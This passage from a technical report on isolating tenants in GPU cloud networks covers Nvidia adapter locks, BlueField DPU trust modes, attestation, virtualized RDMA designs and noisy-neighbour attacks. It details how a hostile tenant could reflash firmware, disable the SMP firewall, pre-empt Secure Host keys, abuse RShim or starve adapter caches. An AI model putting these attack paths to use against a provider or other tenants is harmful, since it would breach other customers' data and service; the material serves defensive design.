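On a bare-metal server, no hypervisor keeps tenant B from accessing the physical function, so B controls the whole adapter. B can load Nvidia's driver or write another, and can run Nvidia's tools for administrators. These include `flint`, which writes new firmware to the adapter, and `mlxconfig`, which changes settings that the adapter stores in flash memory and loads when it starts. Unless the provider locks the adapter, B can use these tools as fully as the provider's staff can.

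There are three locks:

| Lock | What B can't do while it is on | Who can undo it | What still protects A if it is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Install firmware that B wrote | Only the holder of the signing key, normally the vendor | Entry checks at the switch, and M_Keys on other devices |
| Secure Host | Install any firmware or change stored settings | The provider, with a 64-bit key | Signatures still block B's own firmware, but B can turn off the SMP firewall |
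| SMP firewall | Send or receive subnet management packets | Anyone who can change stored settings | M_Keys on other devices |

### Signed firmware

An adapter with this lock checks a digital signature before it installs an update. B can still run the update tool, but the adapter rejects an image that B has altered. Without the lock, B could install firmware that ignores the partition key table and reports a false version number to the provider.

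A valid signature doesn't make firmware safe, because flawed releases are signed too. B might reinstall a release from before July 2026 to bring back the flaws Nvidia disclosed that month. Newer devices have rollback counters or minimum security version numbers, presumably to block such downgrades, but these help only if someone raises the minimum after each fix.

Signing may also leave out the adapter's configuration. Astera Labs, a chip vendor, warns in its blog post *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On* that many products authenticate the main firmware but not configuration data or recovery images. An attacker may then be able to weaken a device without replacing its code.

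### Secure Host

Nvidia's Secure Host feature stops the host from updating the adapter's firmware or changing its stored settings until someone enters a key, according to the *Secure Host* page in the manual for Nvidia's firmware tools. It also blocks untrusted software from accessing the adapter's configuration registers. The feature works on all of Nvidia's network adapters and needs no special firmware image on the ConnectX-4 and later.

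The example key in the manual is 22062011, which looks like a date. If a provider also used dates, a 30-year span would give only about 11,000 possible keys, and the manual doesn't mention a limit on wrong guesses. Like M_Keys, these keys should be random and different for each device.

A new key takes effect only after the driver restarts, so the provider should restart the driver before handing over the server, then confirm that the adapter blocks access.

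If the provider loses a key, no software can recover it. A technician has to fit a jumper on the card, reboot, rewrite the firmware, remove the jumper, reboot again and set a new key. B can't do this without physical access. But if the provider never sets a key, B may be able to set one first, since the manual mentions nothing that would prevent it. If B locked all 32 of the adapters it rents, staff would have to open four servers and repeat the procedure on every card.

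According to an older Nvidia driver manual, Secure Host on ConnectX-3 adapters also hid the M_Key, prevented changes to the port's first GUID and included the SMP firewall. Nvidia's current Secure Host page doesn't list GUID protection, so a provider shouldn't treat the feature as a substitute for a static topology file.

### The SMP firewall

The adapter normally lets the host's driver send and receive subnet management packets. With the firewall on, the adapter's firmware handles all of these packets and passes the driver only the information it needs, such as the subnet manager's address. The subnet manager can still configure B1's adapter, and B's ordinary RDMA works as before, but software on B1 can't pose as a subnet manager.

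The firewall is a single stored setting with no key of its own. An administrator can turn it off with the same command that turns it on, by changing a 1 to a 0. In its security guide, Nvidia therefore tells bare-metal providers to enable Secure Host as well. Nvidia's practical guidelines give the command and list the firewall as defence in depth, but they don't mention Secure Host. An operator who followed only the guidelines could end up with a firewall that B can switch off.

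Oracle locks the firewall with what it calls a secure private key, but doesn't name the locking mechanism. If the mechanism is Secure Host, the key works like a password and isn't half of a cryptographic key pair.

### A second computer on the card

The three locks restrict what B can do to an adapter that B's server still operates. A DPU instead moves control of the adapter to a separate computer. Nvidia's BlueField DPU combines a ConnectX adapter with Arm processor cores that have their own memory, Linux system and management port. (Amazon's Nitro and Microsoft's Azure Boost cards also move network controls off the host.)

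According to Nvidia's *Modes of Operation*, the DPU sends the first packet of each new flow from B1 to a virtual switch running on its Arm cores. If the provider's rules allow the flow, the virtual switch installs a rule in the embedded switch, and later packets in the flow bypass the Arm cores. At startup, B1 has no network access until the virtual switch has loaded its rules, so a DPU that fails to start should block B's traffic rather than pass it unfiltered.

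On InfiniBand, the DPU also takes over subnet management traffic, so a subnet manager or discovery tool must run on its Arm cores rather than on the host.

In most GPU servers, though, the DPU isn't on the back-end fabric. When Nvidia introduced its BlueField-4 design in 2026, it wrote that cloud providers used DPUs to manage front-end traffic, while a different card, the SuperNIC, carried traffic between GPU servers. So even with a DPU in B1, the eight back-end adapters may still need their own locks.

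### The host-trusted default

BlueField cards have three modes:

| Mode | Arm cores on BlueField-3 | Host's status | Default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Inactive | Trusted | SuperNICs |
| DPU | Run the provider's network software | Trusted | DPUs |
| DPU with zero trust | Run the provider's network software | Restricted | No product |

Trusting the host makes sense when one company owns both the server and the data centre. But *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) points out that in a GPU cloud, the host's administrator is often the tenant. Trusting the host by default therefore often means trusting the tenant the provider is trying to contain.

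Nvidia's *NIC Subsystem Management* lists what a BlueField-3 trusts its host to do by default, including updating the card's firmware, accessing its flash memory and changing its congestion control algorithm. By default, the host can also switch the card from DPU mode to NIC mode. After a reset, the Arm cores would be inactive and the provider's virtual switch would no longer run. B's traffic would then face only the checks at the leaf switch, which might be few if the provider relied on the DPU to separate tenants.

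The default also leaves open RShim, a link from the host to the DPU's Arm cores that appears on the host as a device file and a virtual network interface. An owner setting up a server can use it to reset the cores or install a complete new system on the DPU. With access to RShim, B could replace the software that enforces the provider's rules.

Replacing that software could affect more than B's server. If the provider's DPUs wrap tenants' packets in VXLAN, an altered DPU could put A's network number on B's packets, and the leaf switch might accept them as valid.

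In their 2026 audit, Nanos and colleagues looked for RShim from inside machines rented from a handful of providers and found the link present on at least one host. This confirms that the mistake happens in commercial clouds, but the sample is too small to show how often. The team doesn't report using the link to change a DPU.

They also argue that root access and RShim together give a direct way to exploit CVE-2025-23299, the flaw in the management interface of ConnectX and BlueField devices. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the public advisory doesn't name RShim as the affected component.

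### Zero-trust mode

Zero-trust mode prevents the host from managing the DPU. The provider can disable RShim, block firmware updates from the host, deny the host access to hardware counters and a debugging trace, and prevent it from taking ownership of a port. B can't lift these restrictions from B1. The provider changes them from the Arm cores or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that administrators use to manage hardware without going through the host.

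The setup has several traps:

- The restrictions are separate options, so a DPU could be in zero-trust mode with RShim still enabled.
- According to Nvidia's *mlxprivhost*, the manual page for the restriction tool, most restrictions apply at once, but disabling RShim requires a power cycle. If the provider skips it, B could receive a server with the link still open.
- Permissions for individual operations override the general "Restricted" setting. Nvidia's software refuses to apply that setting while certain permissions are explicitly enabled, but the list of those permissions omits two, including the one for updating congestion control. The provider should read back every permission, not just the overall mode.

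Zero trust doesn't work in NIC mode, the default for SuperNICs. A provider with SuperNICs on the back-end fabric could switch them to DPU mode, but would lose the lower power use and better network performance that Nvidia attributes to NIC mode. Secure Host is the more obvious choice for SuperNICs, since Nvidia supports it on all its adapters.

### When B1 goes to the next tenant

Suppose tenant B gives up server B1 and tenant A rents it. The provider wipes the disk and installs a fresh operating system. This removes B's files, but it doesn't change the firmware, settings and GUIDs in the adapters' own flash memory, or the separate Linux system on the DPU.

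If the locks were off, B could have left the SMP firewall disabled, the GUID changed or old firmware installed. A static topology file would probably expose a false GUID quickly. Altered software on the DPU would be worse, since it could watch or redirect A's traffic and survive every reinstallation of the host.

The provider can read back the adapter's firmware versions and settings, which would catch ordinary changes. But the firmware itself supplies those readings, so corrupted firmware could return the expected values.

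Nanos and colleagues advise providers to reinstall the DPU's operating system and reflash its firmware between tenants, which replaces the code rather than checking it. Doing this through the BMC is safer than doing it through the host. Reflashing may not reset the stored settings, so the provider should restore those separately.

Attestation provides evidence about which code the adapter is running. Nvidia added it to the ConnectX-7 as a way for the BMC to question the adapter:

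1. The BMC requests a report using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices.
2. The adapter returns hashes of its firmware, signed with a key that its certificate vouches for.
3. The provider's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia.

Nvidia's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* identifies the online service that provides those values for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. If the signature and hashes match, the provider knows that the device is genuine and has loaded firmware that Nvidia released. The firmware could still have flaws, and the check might miss code that B injected into the running adapter's memory. A power cycle should clear such code unless B also wrote it to flash.

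The reports differ by device, as Nvidia's *ConnectX-7 Measurements*, Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Measurements* and Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* set out:

| Device | What Nvidia's reference values can confirm | What a matching report could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | Startup code and main firmware | An SMP firewall that is off |
| BlueField-3 | Firmware of the adapter, the Arm cores and the security processor | Changes to the Linux system on the Arm cores |
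| ConnectX-8 | Firmware, its security version and its configuration, and that no debug token is in use | Probably an SMP firewall that is off |

The ConnectX-8 entry is uncertain because Nvidia doesn't say exactly which settings "firmware configuration" covers. But Nvidia publishes a single reference value for it, so it probably doesn't include settings that vary by provider. Debug tokens matter because some of them, judging by their names, let an adapter run debugging firmware.

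The BlueField-3 report also contains hashes of the card's security configuration, but Nvidia supplies no reference values for them. A provider could record the hashes before the first rental and compare them with the hashes reported after each tenant leaves. The provider would still need to reinstall the Arm-side Linux, because the report has no entry for it.

For B1, the provider could combine these measures in this order:

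1. Disconnect B1 from the fabric and start it from a clean image. If staff entered a Secure Host key while B's software was still running, B could capture it.
2. Unlock the adapters, reflash them and restore their settings. Reinstall the DPU's system through the BMC.
3. Turn on the SMP firewall, set new Secure Host keys and put the DPU in zero-trust mode.
4. Power-cycle the server so that the changes take effect.
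5. Check the attestation reports, then try to change a setting as root on the host. The attempt should fail.

The last test is useful because attestation may not show whether the locks are on. The test also gives the provider the same access as A, with root on the host but no keys.

### BlueField-4 and the back-end adapters

Nvidia's BlueField Astra, announced at CES 2026, extends the DPU's control to the back-end fabric. It is part of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale GPU system. In each server, a BlueField-4 DPU configures every ConnectX-9 back-end adapter over a dedicated connection, and the tenant's operating system has no access to the adapters' management functions.

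Gradient traffic still doesn't pass through the DPU. In August 2026, Nvidia explained that the BlueField-4 DPU installs the network rules and the ConnectX-9 adapters enforce them. Each server has four back-end paths of 1.6 Tbit/s, or 6.4 Tbit/s in total, while the DPU's network interface carries 0.8 Tbit/s. Sending all back-end traffic through the DPU would cut back-end bandwidth to an eighth.

For a bare-metal provider, this is better than locking each adapter against its own host. B would have no management access to block, and the provider could apply its rules before B's software starts. But this doesn't help A and B on their H100 servers, which lack the necessary connections.

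Nvidia says that tenant software can't disable or bypass the controls. That holds only if the ConnectX-9 firmware is sound and B can't get into the DPU, and nobody outside Nvidia seems to have published a test of either condition. Nvidia also doesn't say in its two posts whether BlueField-4 trusts the host by default, as BlueField-3 does. A buyer should ask, because an open link to the DPU would now expose the back-end adapters as well.

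Nvidia has added functions to the DPU since August, according to *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026), a November interview with Nvidia's networking chief, Gilad Shainer. They include Sentry, which Nvidia (2026) describes as monitoring and containing AI agents from isolated hardware. Shainer said that BlueField collects telemetry "from everything, from memory, from storage".

If the provider runs such monitoring, A gets protection from B but has to trust the provider more, which some customers may not accept. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI labs that rent bare-metal clusters generally limit the operator to read-only access to their systems. Before renting a server with a DPU that it can't inspect, such a lab would want to know what the provider can read through the DPU.

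## Virtualized RDMA designs beyond SR-IOV

A virtual function (VF) gives a guest direct access to an adapter but ties the guest to that adapter. Cloud providers want to pack many tenants onto a server, let each tenant choose its own private addresses, and move virtual machines and containers between servers without changing their addresses. VFs make this difficult because, as Kim and colleagues explain, the physical network has to route packets to each container's virtual address. When a container moves, the provider must reconfigure a physical switch, and in a large cloud the switches would need a route for every container.

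On ordinary networks, the software switch on each host translates virtual network addresses into physical ones. RDMA bypasses that switch, so the provider has to put its software elsewhere. The main design choice is which RDMA operations pass through that software.

Control-path operations prepare for communication, for example by creating a queue pair, connecting it or registering memory. Data-path operations move the data. A slower control path delays a training job only slightly, because the job sets up most of its connections at the start and keeps them. Wang and colleagues put the delay from checking permissions through a separate program on the host at 20 to 35 microseconds per request. A similar delay on every data transfer would cancel much of the benefit of RDMA.

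Four designs show the main options: HyV (2015), FreeFlow (2019), MasQ (2020) and Alibaba's Stellar (2025).

| Operation | Virtual function | HyV, MasQ and Stellar | FreeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create or connect a queue pair | Guest to adapter | Through host software | Through host software |
| Register memory | Guest to adapter | Through host software | Through host software |
| Send, read or write data | Guest to adapter | Guest to adapter | Through host software |

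All four designs need a host that the provider controls, which rules out bare-metal rentals. The example here therefore assumes again that A and B rent virtual machines on one shared server.

### HyV

Pfefferle, Stuedi and colleagues (2015), in *A Hybrid I/O Virtualization Framework for RDMA-capable Network Interfaces*, split the adapter's driver in two. One half runs in the guest and the other on the host. When a program in A's virtual machine registers a buffer, HyV takes these steps:

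1. The guest's half passes the request to the host's half.
2. The host finds the physical pages that hold the buffer and pins them, so that the operating system can't move them or use them for something else.
3. The host gives the pages to the adapter's normal driver, which writes their addresses into the adapter's translation table.

Creating a queue pair works similarly, except that the host then maps the queue pair into A's memory so that A's program can post work requests without involving the hypervisor.

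On an InfiniBand adapter, remote reads took about as long under HyV as they did without virtualization. Registering memory took about twice as long under HyV as without virtualization, and four times as long with a VF on the same adapter. For a 1 MB buffer, HyV pinned 1 MB of memory, while passing the device straight through to the guest pinned all 16 GB of the virtual machine's memory.

In exchange, HyV gives up the separate IOMMU map that each VF has, because its guests share one device with one PCIe address. If guests A and B both use guest address 0x20000 for different physical pages, the IOMMU can't map that address to both. The host therefore has to translate the addresses, and the separation between A's memory and B's depends on the adapter's table and memory keys.

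The host software must never register A's pages for B. It must also keep each page pinned until the adapter has deleted the page's entry. If the host reassigned a page from B to A before then, B could still access it through the old entry.

Pfefferle and colleagues note that the host can apply firewall rules, quotas and isolation rules when it creates a queue pair. Their experiments measured speed, memory use and processor load, but didn't include a hostile guest.

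### FreeFlow

Kim and colleagues object that HyV's host can't see or control the data once a connection exists. Their system, FreeFlow, sends both control operations and data through a software router on each host. Programs use a library that looks like the standard RDMA library but passes their requests to the router, and only the router uses the adapter. The router and the container can share physical memory to avoid copying data.

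The router can limit, measure or stop a tenant's traffic at any time. It also translates virtual addresses, so the physical network only has to deliver packets to the right host. In real applications, Kim and colleagues measured up to 14.6 times the throughput of conventional virtual networking over TCP/IP.

The drawback is that software has to handle every request, which takes processor time and becomes harder as networks get faster. In *JANUS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured their own system's throughput at up to 8.63 times FreeFlow's on a 200 Gbit/s network.

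FreeFlow also makes every container on a host rely on the router for isolation. The router can access all of their shared buffers and must restrict each container to its own. The adapter reads and writes the router's memory, so the IOMMU can't separate one container from another. A flaw in the router could therefore expose every tenant on the host. Kim and colleagues tested FreeFlow's performance with benchmarks and with TensorFlow and Spark, but these tests don't measure its resistance to attack.

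### MasQ

*MasQ* (short for "queue masquerade") returns the data path to the hardware. He, Wang and colleagues (2020) based the design on the observation that all RDMA communication uses at least one queue pair, so a provider that controls the queue pairs can isolate tenants and apply security rules without handling the data.

Suppose A's virtual machine wants to connect to another of A's machines, at the virtual address 10.1.0.3:

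1. A's program asks to connect its queue pair to 10.1.0.3.
2. The driver in the guest passes the request to MasQ's driver on the host.
3. The host's driver checks the request against the security rules for A's network and refuses it if they don't allow the connection.
4. If they do, the driver looks up which physical server holds 10.1.0.3 in A's network. It writes that server's address into the queue pair's settings on the adapter.
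5. The adapter sends the data to the physical address, while A's program still sees only 10.1.0.3.

Tenants A and B can both use 10.1.0.3 because the host looks up each tenant's addresses separately. B can't direct a connection to A's machine because the host's driver fills in the physical destination.

This works for connected queue pairs, which have one fixed destination. Datagram queue pairs are harder to control because the program supplies a destination with each message. The host would have to check each message or refuse to create datagram queue pairs.

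Revoking a rule is also harder than applying it. Chen and colleagues point out that MasQ doesn't inspect packets after it has allowed a queue pair to connect. If a tenant withdrew permission for a connection already in use, deleting the rule wouldn't stop the data. The host's driver would also have to put the queue pair into its error state, in which the adapter stops processing its traffic. The driver would need an accurate record of which connections each rule allowed, because any connection missing from the record would stay open.

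Chen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could pass the set-up check and later forge packet headers to hijack someone else's connection. How serious this is depends on where B is. If B's virtual machine runs under MasQ, the adapter builds RDMA headers from host-approved settings, so B can't simply change them. B could still build RoCE packets in software and send them through its ordinary network card, so the provider must stop those packets from reaching the adapters' physical addresses.

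A bare-metal tenant on the same fabric would be more dangerous, because no host driver checks what it sends. A provider that rents out both bare-metal servers and virtual machines therefore still needs the leaf switches to keep tenants apart. The MasQ paper reports tests of the system's scalability and its performance with typical applications, but no attempts to attack it.

### Where Alibaba's virtual functions failed

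Alibaba used VFs for several years before replacing them with Stellar. Each secure container, which runs inside a small virtual machine, had at least one VF and one GPU. Lu and colleagues describe the problems with this setup.

Alibaba had to choose the number of VFs when the server started, because adding a third VF to two running ones meant removing both first. Creating many spares in advance would have taken a lot of memory. Each VF set up 63 queues, which together took 2.4 GB, so a hundred VFs would have needed 240 GB.

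Containers also started slowly, because the hypervisor had to pin all of their memory first. Pinning 1.6 TB took 390 seconds.

The server's PCIe switches also limited how many VFs could use GPUDirect RDMA. The switch needed each such VF's PCIe address in a lookup table, and on one server model that table had only 32 entries. The server's four adapters could therefore support eight VFs each, or 32 in total, presumably because every switch had to list the VFs of all four adapters. Some of Alibaba's inference servers held more than 100 containers, so many of them couldn't use GPUDirect RDMA.

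On another server model, the settings that made GPUDirect RDMA fast for containers slowed the host's own TCP traffic. A customer noticed the slowdown before Alibaba found the cause, and Lu and colleagues still don't know exactly why the settings conflict.

The adapter's forwarding rules caused two more problems. In one cluster, rules for TCP came before those for RDMA in the table that all containers shared, so the adapter took longer to find the right rule for each RDMA packet. The second problem was that two VFs on different adapters in the same server couldn't communicate. The driver treated them as local and filled in zeros for their hardware addresses, but the packets had to pass through an external switch, which discarded them as corrupt.

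None of these failures let one tenant read another's data. But the forwarding rules that slowed RDMA also put each container's traffic into the right VXLAN network, so Alibaba depended on them for isolation as well as speed.

### Stellar's virtual device

Stellar gives each container two virtual devices, one for RDMA and one for all other traffic. The RDMA device follows the design of HyV and MasQ. The host handles requests to create or change queue pairs and to register memory, and it can apply security rules to those requests. The container gets its own doorbell register on the adapter, and the adapter reads and writes the container's registered memory directly.

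In Stellar, all the virtual RDMA devices on an adapter share one PCIe address, so adding a container doesn't take another entry in the PCIe switch's table. Stellar supports about 64,000 virtual devices and can create one in 1.5 seconds. It runs on Alibaba's own 400 Gbit/s adapter, which uses programmable chips.

Non-RDMA traffic still goes through forwarding rules and VXLAN, and performs about 5% worse than with VFs. Lu and colleagues accept this because training jobs use TCP mostly for control messages. RDMA traffic no longer uses those rules, so one tenant's TCP traffic can't slow another's RDMA by lengthening the search through the rule table.

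With this change, the adapter also no longer wraps each container's RDMA packets in VXLAN. Lu and colleagues don't explain how Stellar now separates tenants' RDMA traffic on the fabric. If it works like MasQ, the separation depends on the host approving each connection correctly.

### Pinning memory on demand

Stellar pins no memory when a container starts. When a device first needs a piece of memory, the host pins the surrounding 2 MiB block and adds it to the IOMMU's map. The host records the block, so later transfers don't require pinning or mapping it again.

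Lu and colleagues compared start-up times for containers with GPUs, using their own version of the HyV and MasQ approach as the baseline:

| Container's memory | HyV/MasQ approach | Stellar |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GiB | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 160 GiB | 37 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.6 TiB | 305 seconds | 20 seconds |

The largest container started about 15 times faster. Lu and colleagues also mention a 30-fold improvement, but these measurements don't support it. HyV pinned only 1 MB in its developers' own test, but the baseline here was slow, probably because these containers also have GPUs, which need access to the container's memory too.

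Pinning on demand introduced a fault that VFs didn't have:

1. A container's GPU driver happened to place a command queue next to the adapter's doorbell in the container's address space.
2. When the GPU needed the queue, the host mapped the whole 2 MiB block for it, including the doorbell.
3. The RDMA program ended and the host released the doorbell. But the GPU was still using the rest of the block, so the old mapping stayed in the IOMMU.
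4. The container reused the doorbell's address for a new GPU command queue. The host saw that the block was already mapped and didn't update it.
5. The GPU tried to read its commands and reached the adapter's doorbell instead, which caused errors it couldn't recover from.

Alibaba fixed this by moving doorbells to a separate address range that on-demand pinning doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues treat the fault as a cause of crashes inside one container. If the host had meanwhile given the same doorbell to another tenant, the first tenant's GPU could have reached it, which would also have made the fault an isolation problem. Lu and colleagues don't report that this happened.

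### The extended translation table

With a VF, the adapter translates a container's memory addresses twice, once with its own table and once through the IOMMU. It can cache the IOMMU's translations for only tens of thousands of pages.

Lu and colleagues tested this with a 200 Gbit/s ConnectX-6, using 4 KB pages to create the worst case. Throughput between GPUs fell from 190 to 170 Gbit/s for messages above 2 MB, and to about 150 Gbit/s above 32 MB, because the adapter had to request address translations from the IOMMU more often.

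Stellar's extended table stores the real physical address and records whether it belongs to a GPU or to main memory. For GPU memory, the adapter marks the request as already translated, as with ATS, so the request goes straight to the GPU. Requests for main memory still go through the IOMMU. With this table, Stellar reached 393 Gbit/s between GPUs. The HyV and MasQ approach reached 141 Gbit/s because its traffic went up to the processor's PCIe controller and back down.

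### What separates A from B in Stellar

Lu and colleagues describe Stellar's three isolation mechanisms in a single paragraph. Each virtual machine has its own registers on the adapter, so one can't use another's. The host's driver allocates all RDMA resources and can add further restrictions. Stellar also gives each virtual machine its own protection domain, a standard RDMA feature that groups queue pairs with memory regions. A queue pair can access a memory region only if both are in the same domain.

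If B learns the memory key for one of A's buffers and tries to use it through B's own queue pair, the adapter rejects the request because the queue pair and the buffer are in different domains. But this check wouldn't stop a forged packet that reached A's queue pair with the right key, because that queue pair and the buffer are in the same domain. Stellar therefore also has to keep B from connecting to A's queue pairs or sending them forged packets.

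Protection domains are a weaker boundary than VFs with separate IOMMU maps. If a wrong entry in the adapter's table pointed tenant B's queue pair at tenant A's memory, the IOMMU could still block a request from B's VF, because B's map wouldn't include that memory. Stellar's virtual devices share a PCIe address, so the IOMMU can't tell A's requests from B's. Stellar's requests for GPU memory bypass the IOMMU, so if the host's driver wrote the wrong GPU address into B's entry, B could overwrite part of A's model.

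Stellar puts the host between the guest and the adapter's control functions. A host driver that checks each request and writes its own commands to the adapter could block the kind of crafted input behind the two VF flaws that Nvidia disclosed in July 2026. Attackers can then target the driver itself, but a provider can usually repair host software more easily than adapter firmware.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how carefully Alibaba wrote the driver, and the published tests provide little evidence of that. Lu and colleagues found that RDMA was almost as fast in a secure container as on bare metal, and that training on 256 GPUs took nearly the same time in secure and ordinary containers. They didn't test a hostile tenant, and outsiders would have trouble doing so because Stellar needs Alibaba's own adapter.

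Stellar had run in Alibaba's serverless AI platform for more than a year when Lu and colleagues described it in 2025. They report that it cut container start-up time by a factor of 15, raised average RDMA throughput by 1.37% and shortened switch queues by 90%.

Stellar's training speedups come from a separate feature that spreads each connection's packets over 128 network paths. In tests on 1,024 GPUs, it was 0.72% faster on average than a ConnectX-7 system when the scheduler placed communicating GPUs close together. With random placement, it was 6% faster on average and 14% at best. Those tests used ordinary containers, so they don't measure the benefit of the new virtual device.

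### Checking every packet

Chen and colleagues designed JANUS to defend against a hostile tenant who may have root on its own server and forge any part of an RDMA packet. JANUS runs on the DPU in each server and checks every packet against the provider's rules, so revoking a rule can take effect without anyone finding and closing the affected connection.

JANUS's rules can also distinguish between RDMA operations, for example by letting one machine read another's memory but not write to it. An ordinary firewall rule matches only on addresses, ports and the protocol, so it would have to allow or block the whole connection.

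Other systems put such checks in the switches. Packets between two virtual machines on the same server then have to travel out to the switch and back, while a DPU can check them inside the server. JANUS had up to 63.1% lower latency than Bedrock, which uses switches.

Chen and colleagues wrote JANUS rules against attacks from earlier research, including the connection hijacking that Rothenberger and colleagues described. On BlueField-3 DPUs, JANUS kept up with a 200 Gbit/s network, and 99% of operations finished within 4.33 microseconds. The JANUS evaluation is better evidence about hostile tenants than the tests of HyV, FreeFlow, MasQ or Stellar, although rules written for known attacks may miss new ones.

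A provider of GPU clusters would have trouble using JANUS on the back-end fabric. Most GPU servers don't have a DPU there, and the eight adapters in one of A's H100 servers carry a total of 3,200 Gbit/s, 16 times the speed of the network JANUS was tested on. JANUS also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the DPU, so on a bare-metal server the provider would first have to turn on the DPU's zero-trust mode.

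## Interference and information leaks through shared adapters and switches

JANUS, like partition keys and separate routing tables, determines which packets may pass. Tenant B can still harm tenant A with packets that all these controls allow, because the two share some hardware. When B keeps that hardware busy, A's work has to wait.

Performance isolation means that nothing B does can push A below the speed the provider promised. A side channel is a shared resource whose timing lets B learn something about A. A covert channel also relies on timing, but it requires a program inside A's environment that leaks data by deliberately making a shared resource slow or fast.

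| Shared resource | Where it is | What happens when B uses too much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache of connection state | Adapter | The adapter has to fetch A's connection data from the host's memory again |
| Cache of address translations and permissions | Adapter | The same happens to the records for A's registered memory |
| Cache of work requests | Adapter | The adapter has to fetch A's requests again |
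| Processing units | Adapter | A's requests wait their turn |
| PCIe bandwidth | Between adapter and host | The adapter can't get data fast enough to fill the network link |
| Buffers and links | Switches | A's packets queue behind B's |

Adapters can cap a tenant's bandwidth, but their caches are harder to divide because software can't take cache space back from a tenant. Wang and colleagues, who built the MTRDMA quota system, put the on-chip cache of a ConnectX-6 at about 2 MB.

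### Slowing a neighbour on the same adapter

In *Understanding RDMA Microarchitecture Resources for Performance Isolation* (2023), Kong, Chen and colleagues tested whether the isolation features of commercial adapters work against a tenant that deliberately wastes these resources. They connected two servers with 100 Gbit/s ConnectX-5 adapters and ran a victim tenant and an attacker tenant on both. Each tenant had its own SR-IOV virtual function and its own hardware traffic class, a separate queue in the adapter with a guaranteed share of the bandwidth.

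The victim reached 80 Gbit/s alone and should have kept 50 Gbit/s when the attacker started sending. It fell to 2 Gbit/s, although the attacker sent only 1 Gbit/s.

Kong and colleagues also tested the resources separately, with no isolation features turned on:

| What the neighbour did | Victim alone | Victim with neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Kept registering memory | 96.6 Gbit/s | 95.9 Gbit/s |
| Kept deregistering memory | 96.6 Gbit/s | 48.0 Gbit/s |
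| Sent many atomic operations | About 60 million reads a second | About 3 million reads a second |
| Triggered a certain receiver error | 97.07 Gbit/s | 0.018 Gbit/s |

A program deregisters memory when it no longer needs a buffer. The attacker in that test sent no data, so a bandwidth limit would not have affected it. Kong and colleagues suspect that the adapter empties its whole translation cache each time memory is deregistered, to avoid using an outdated entry. If so, a bigger cache wouldn't help.

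Atomic operations, which read and change a value in one step, take more of the adapter's processing time than ordinary reads and writes. The receiver error was worse because it stalled the processing units completely, stopping even traffic in the opposite direction. The same error broke the victim's connections on an Intel adapter but did no harm on a Chelsio adapter, which runs RDMA over TCP.

From these findings the team built Husky, a test suite that pairs 52 attacking workloads with 20 victims. Husky counts isolation as intact if the victim's throughput T satisfies

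$$T \geq (1 - \alpha)\,\min(T_{\text{alone}},\, G)$$

where T_alone is the victim's throughput without an attacker, G is its guarantee, and α is the tolerance, which the team set to 25%. A victim that reaches 60 Gbit/s alone and has a guarantee of 50 must therefore keep at least 37.5.

Virtual functions combined with traffic classes passed Husky's tests in which the attacker competed only for bandwidth. Of Husky's six other groups of tests, which target the caches, processing units and PCIe bandwidth, the combination passed only the one covering receiver errors on reliable connections.

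One victim ran allreduce, the operation that sums gradients in a training job, on virtual machines across four servers. The attacker had virtual machines on only two of them. Simply using a lot of bandwidth had almost no effect on allreduce, but wasting PCIe bandwidth slowed it by 27.3%, and filling the caches slowed it by almost half. Triggering errors stopped it entirely, even though the attacker used less than 0.5 Gbit/s. Allreduce waits for its slowest worker, so an attacker wouldn't have to share an adapter with every one of the victim's machines to slow the whole job.

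Nvidia reproduced the results. Kong and colleagues knew of no cloud that let tenants share an ordinary adapter at the time, and customers who wanted an RDMA virtual machine had to rent the whole server. They advised providers not to allow sharing until some defence passed Husky. But Alibaba's later account of its inference servers describes several years of sharing adapters through virtual functions, so at least one large cloud was probably already sharing them.

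*Noisy Neighbor* reports similar tests from October 2025 on a newer card, the BlueField-3, with a virtual function for each container. When the attacker opened more queue pairs and flooded them with requests, the victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 Gbit/s, a loss of about 94%. In another test, the attacker kept accessing new memory addresses to flush the adapter's caches, and the victim's latency rose from 1.56 to 1,746 microseconds within 40 seconds.

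These numbers should be read with caution because the victim started far below the 200 Gbit/s that JANUS handled on the same model. The adapter also seems to divide bandwidth by queue pair rather than by tenant, since three victims with six, three and one queue pairs got 15.9, 7.96 and 2.66 Gbit/s. A tenant could therefore take a larger share by opening more connections. But that can't explain the whole loss, because the attacker stayed below 5 Gbit/s and most of the missing bandwidth went unused.

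The study also reports that cache misses rose from 14.48% to 31.07%. This evidence is weaker because the figures come from Linux's `perf` tool, which normally counts misses in the processor's caches, not the adapter's.

When the researchers applied the obvious remedy and capped the attacking container at 4 Gbit/s, the other containers still lost 73.4% of their bandwidth.

### Defences and the tenants they assume

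Lou, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Harmonic*, looked for a way to measure what each tenant does to the adapter. They put a programmable PCIe switch between the adapter and the host, where it can see every request the adapter makes to the host's memory. Harmonic works in four steps:

1. A modified kernel driver records which tenant owns each queue pair and buffer, and where it sits in physical memory.
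2. The PCIe switch reads the address in each memory request and adds the request to that tenant's count.
3. A program on the host compares each tenant's use with its allowance. It counts an atomic operation as three writes, because atomic operations cost the adapter about that much more.
4. If a tenant exceeds its allowance, the program sends forged congestion notices to that tenant's connections. The adapter reacts as if the network were crowded and slows them down.

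Harmonic passed Husky's tests with a tolerance of 20%, but newer firmware already prevented one of the error attacks, and constant deregistration had a negligible effect on the 25 Gbit/s ConnectX-6 Dx used in the tests. When the attacker targeted the cache or PCIe bandwidth, a victim Redis database had 1.3 to 1.4 times the throughput with Harmonic that it had with virtual functions and traffic classes.

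The prototype raised the latency of a 64-byte read from 3.3 to 5.6 microseconds. Its adapter also has only a sixteenth of the bandwidth of the 400 Gbit/s adapters in A's servers. Lou and colleagues therefore think the measurement should be done inside the adapter, and report that an unnamed company was building part of the design into its next adapter.

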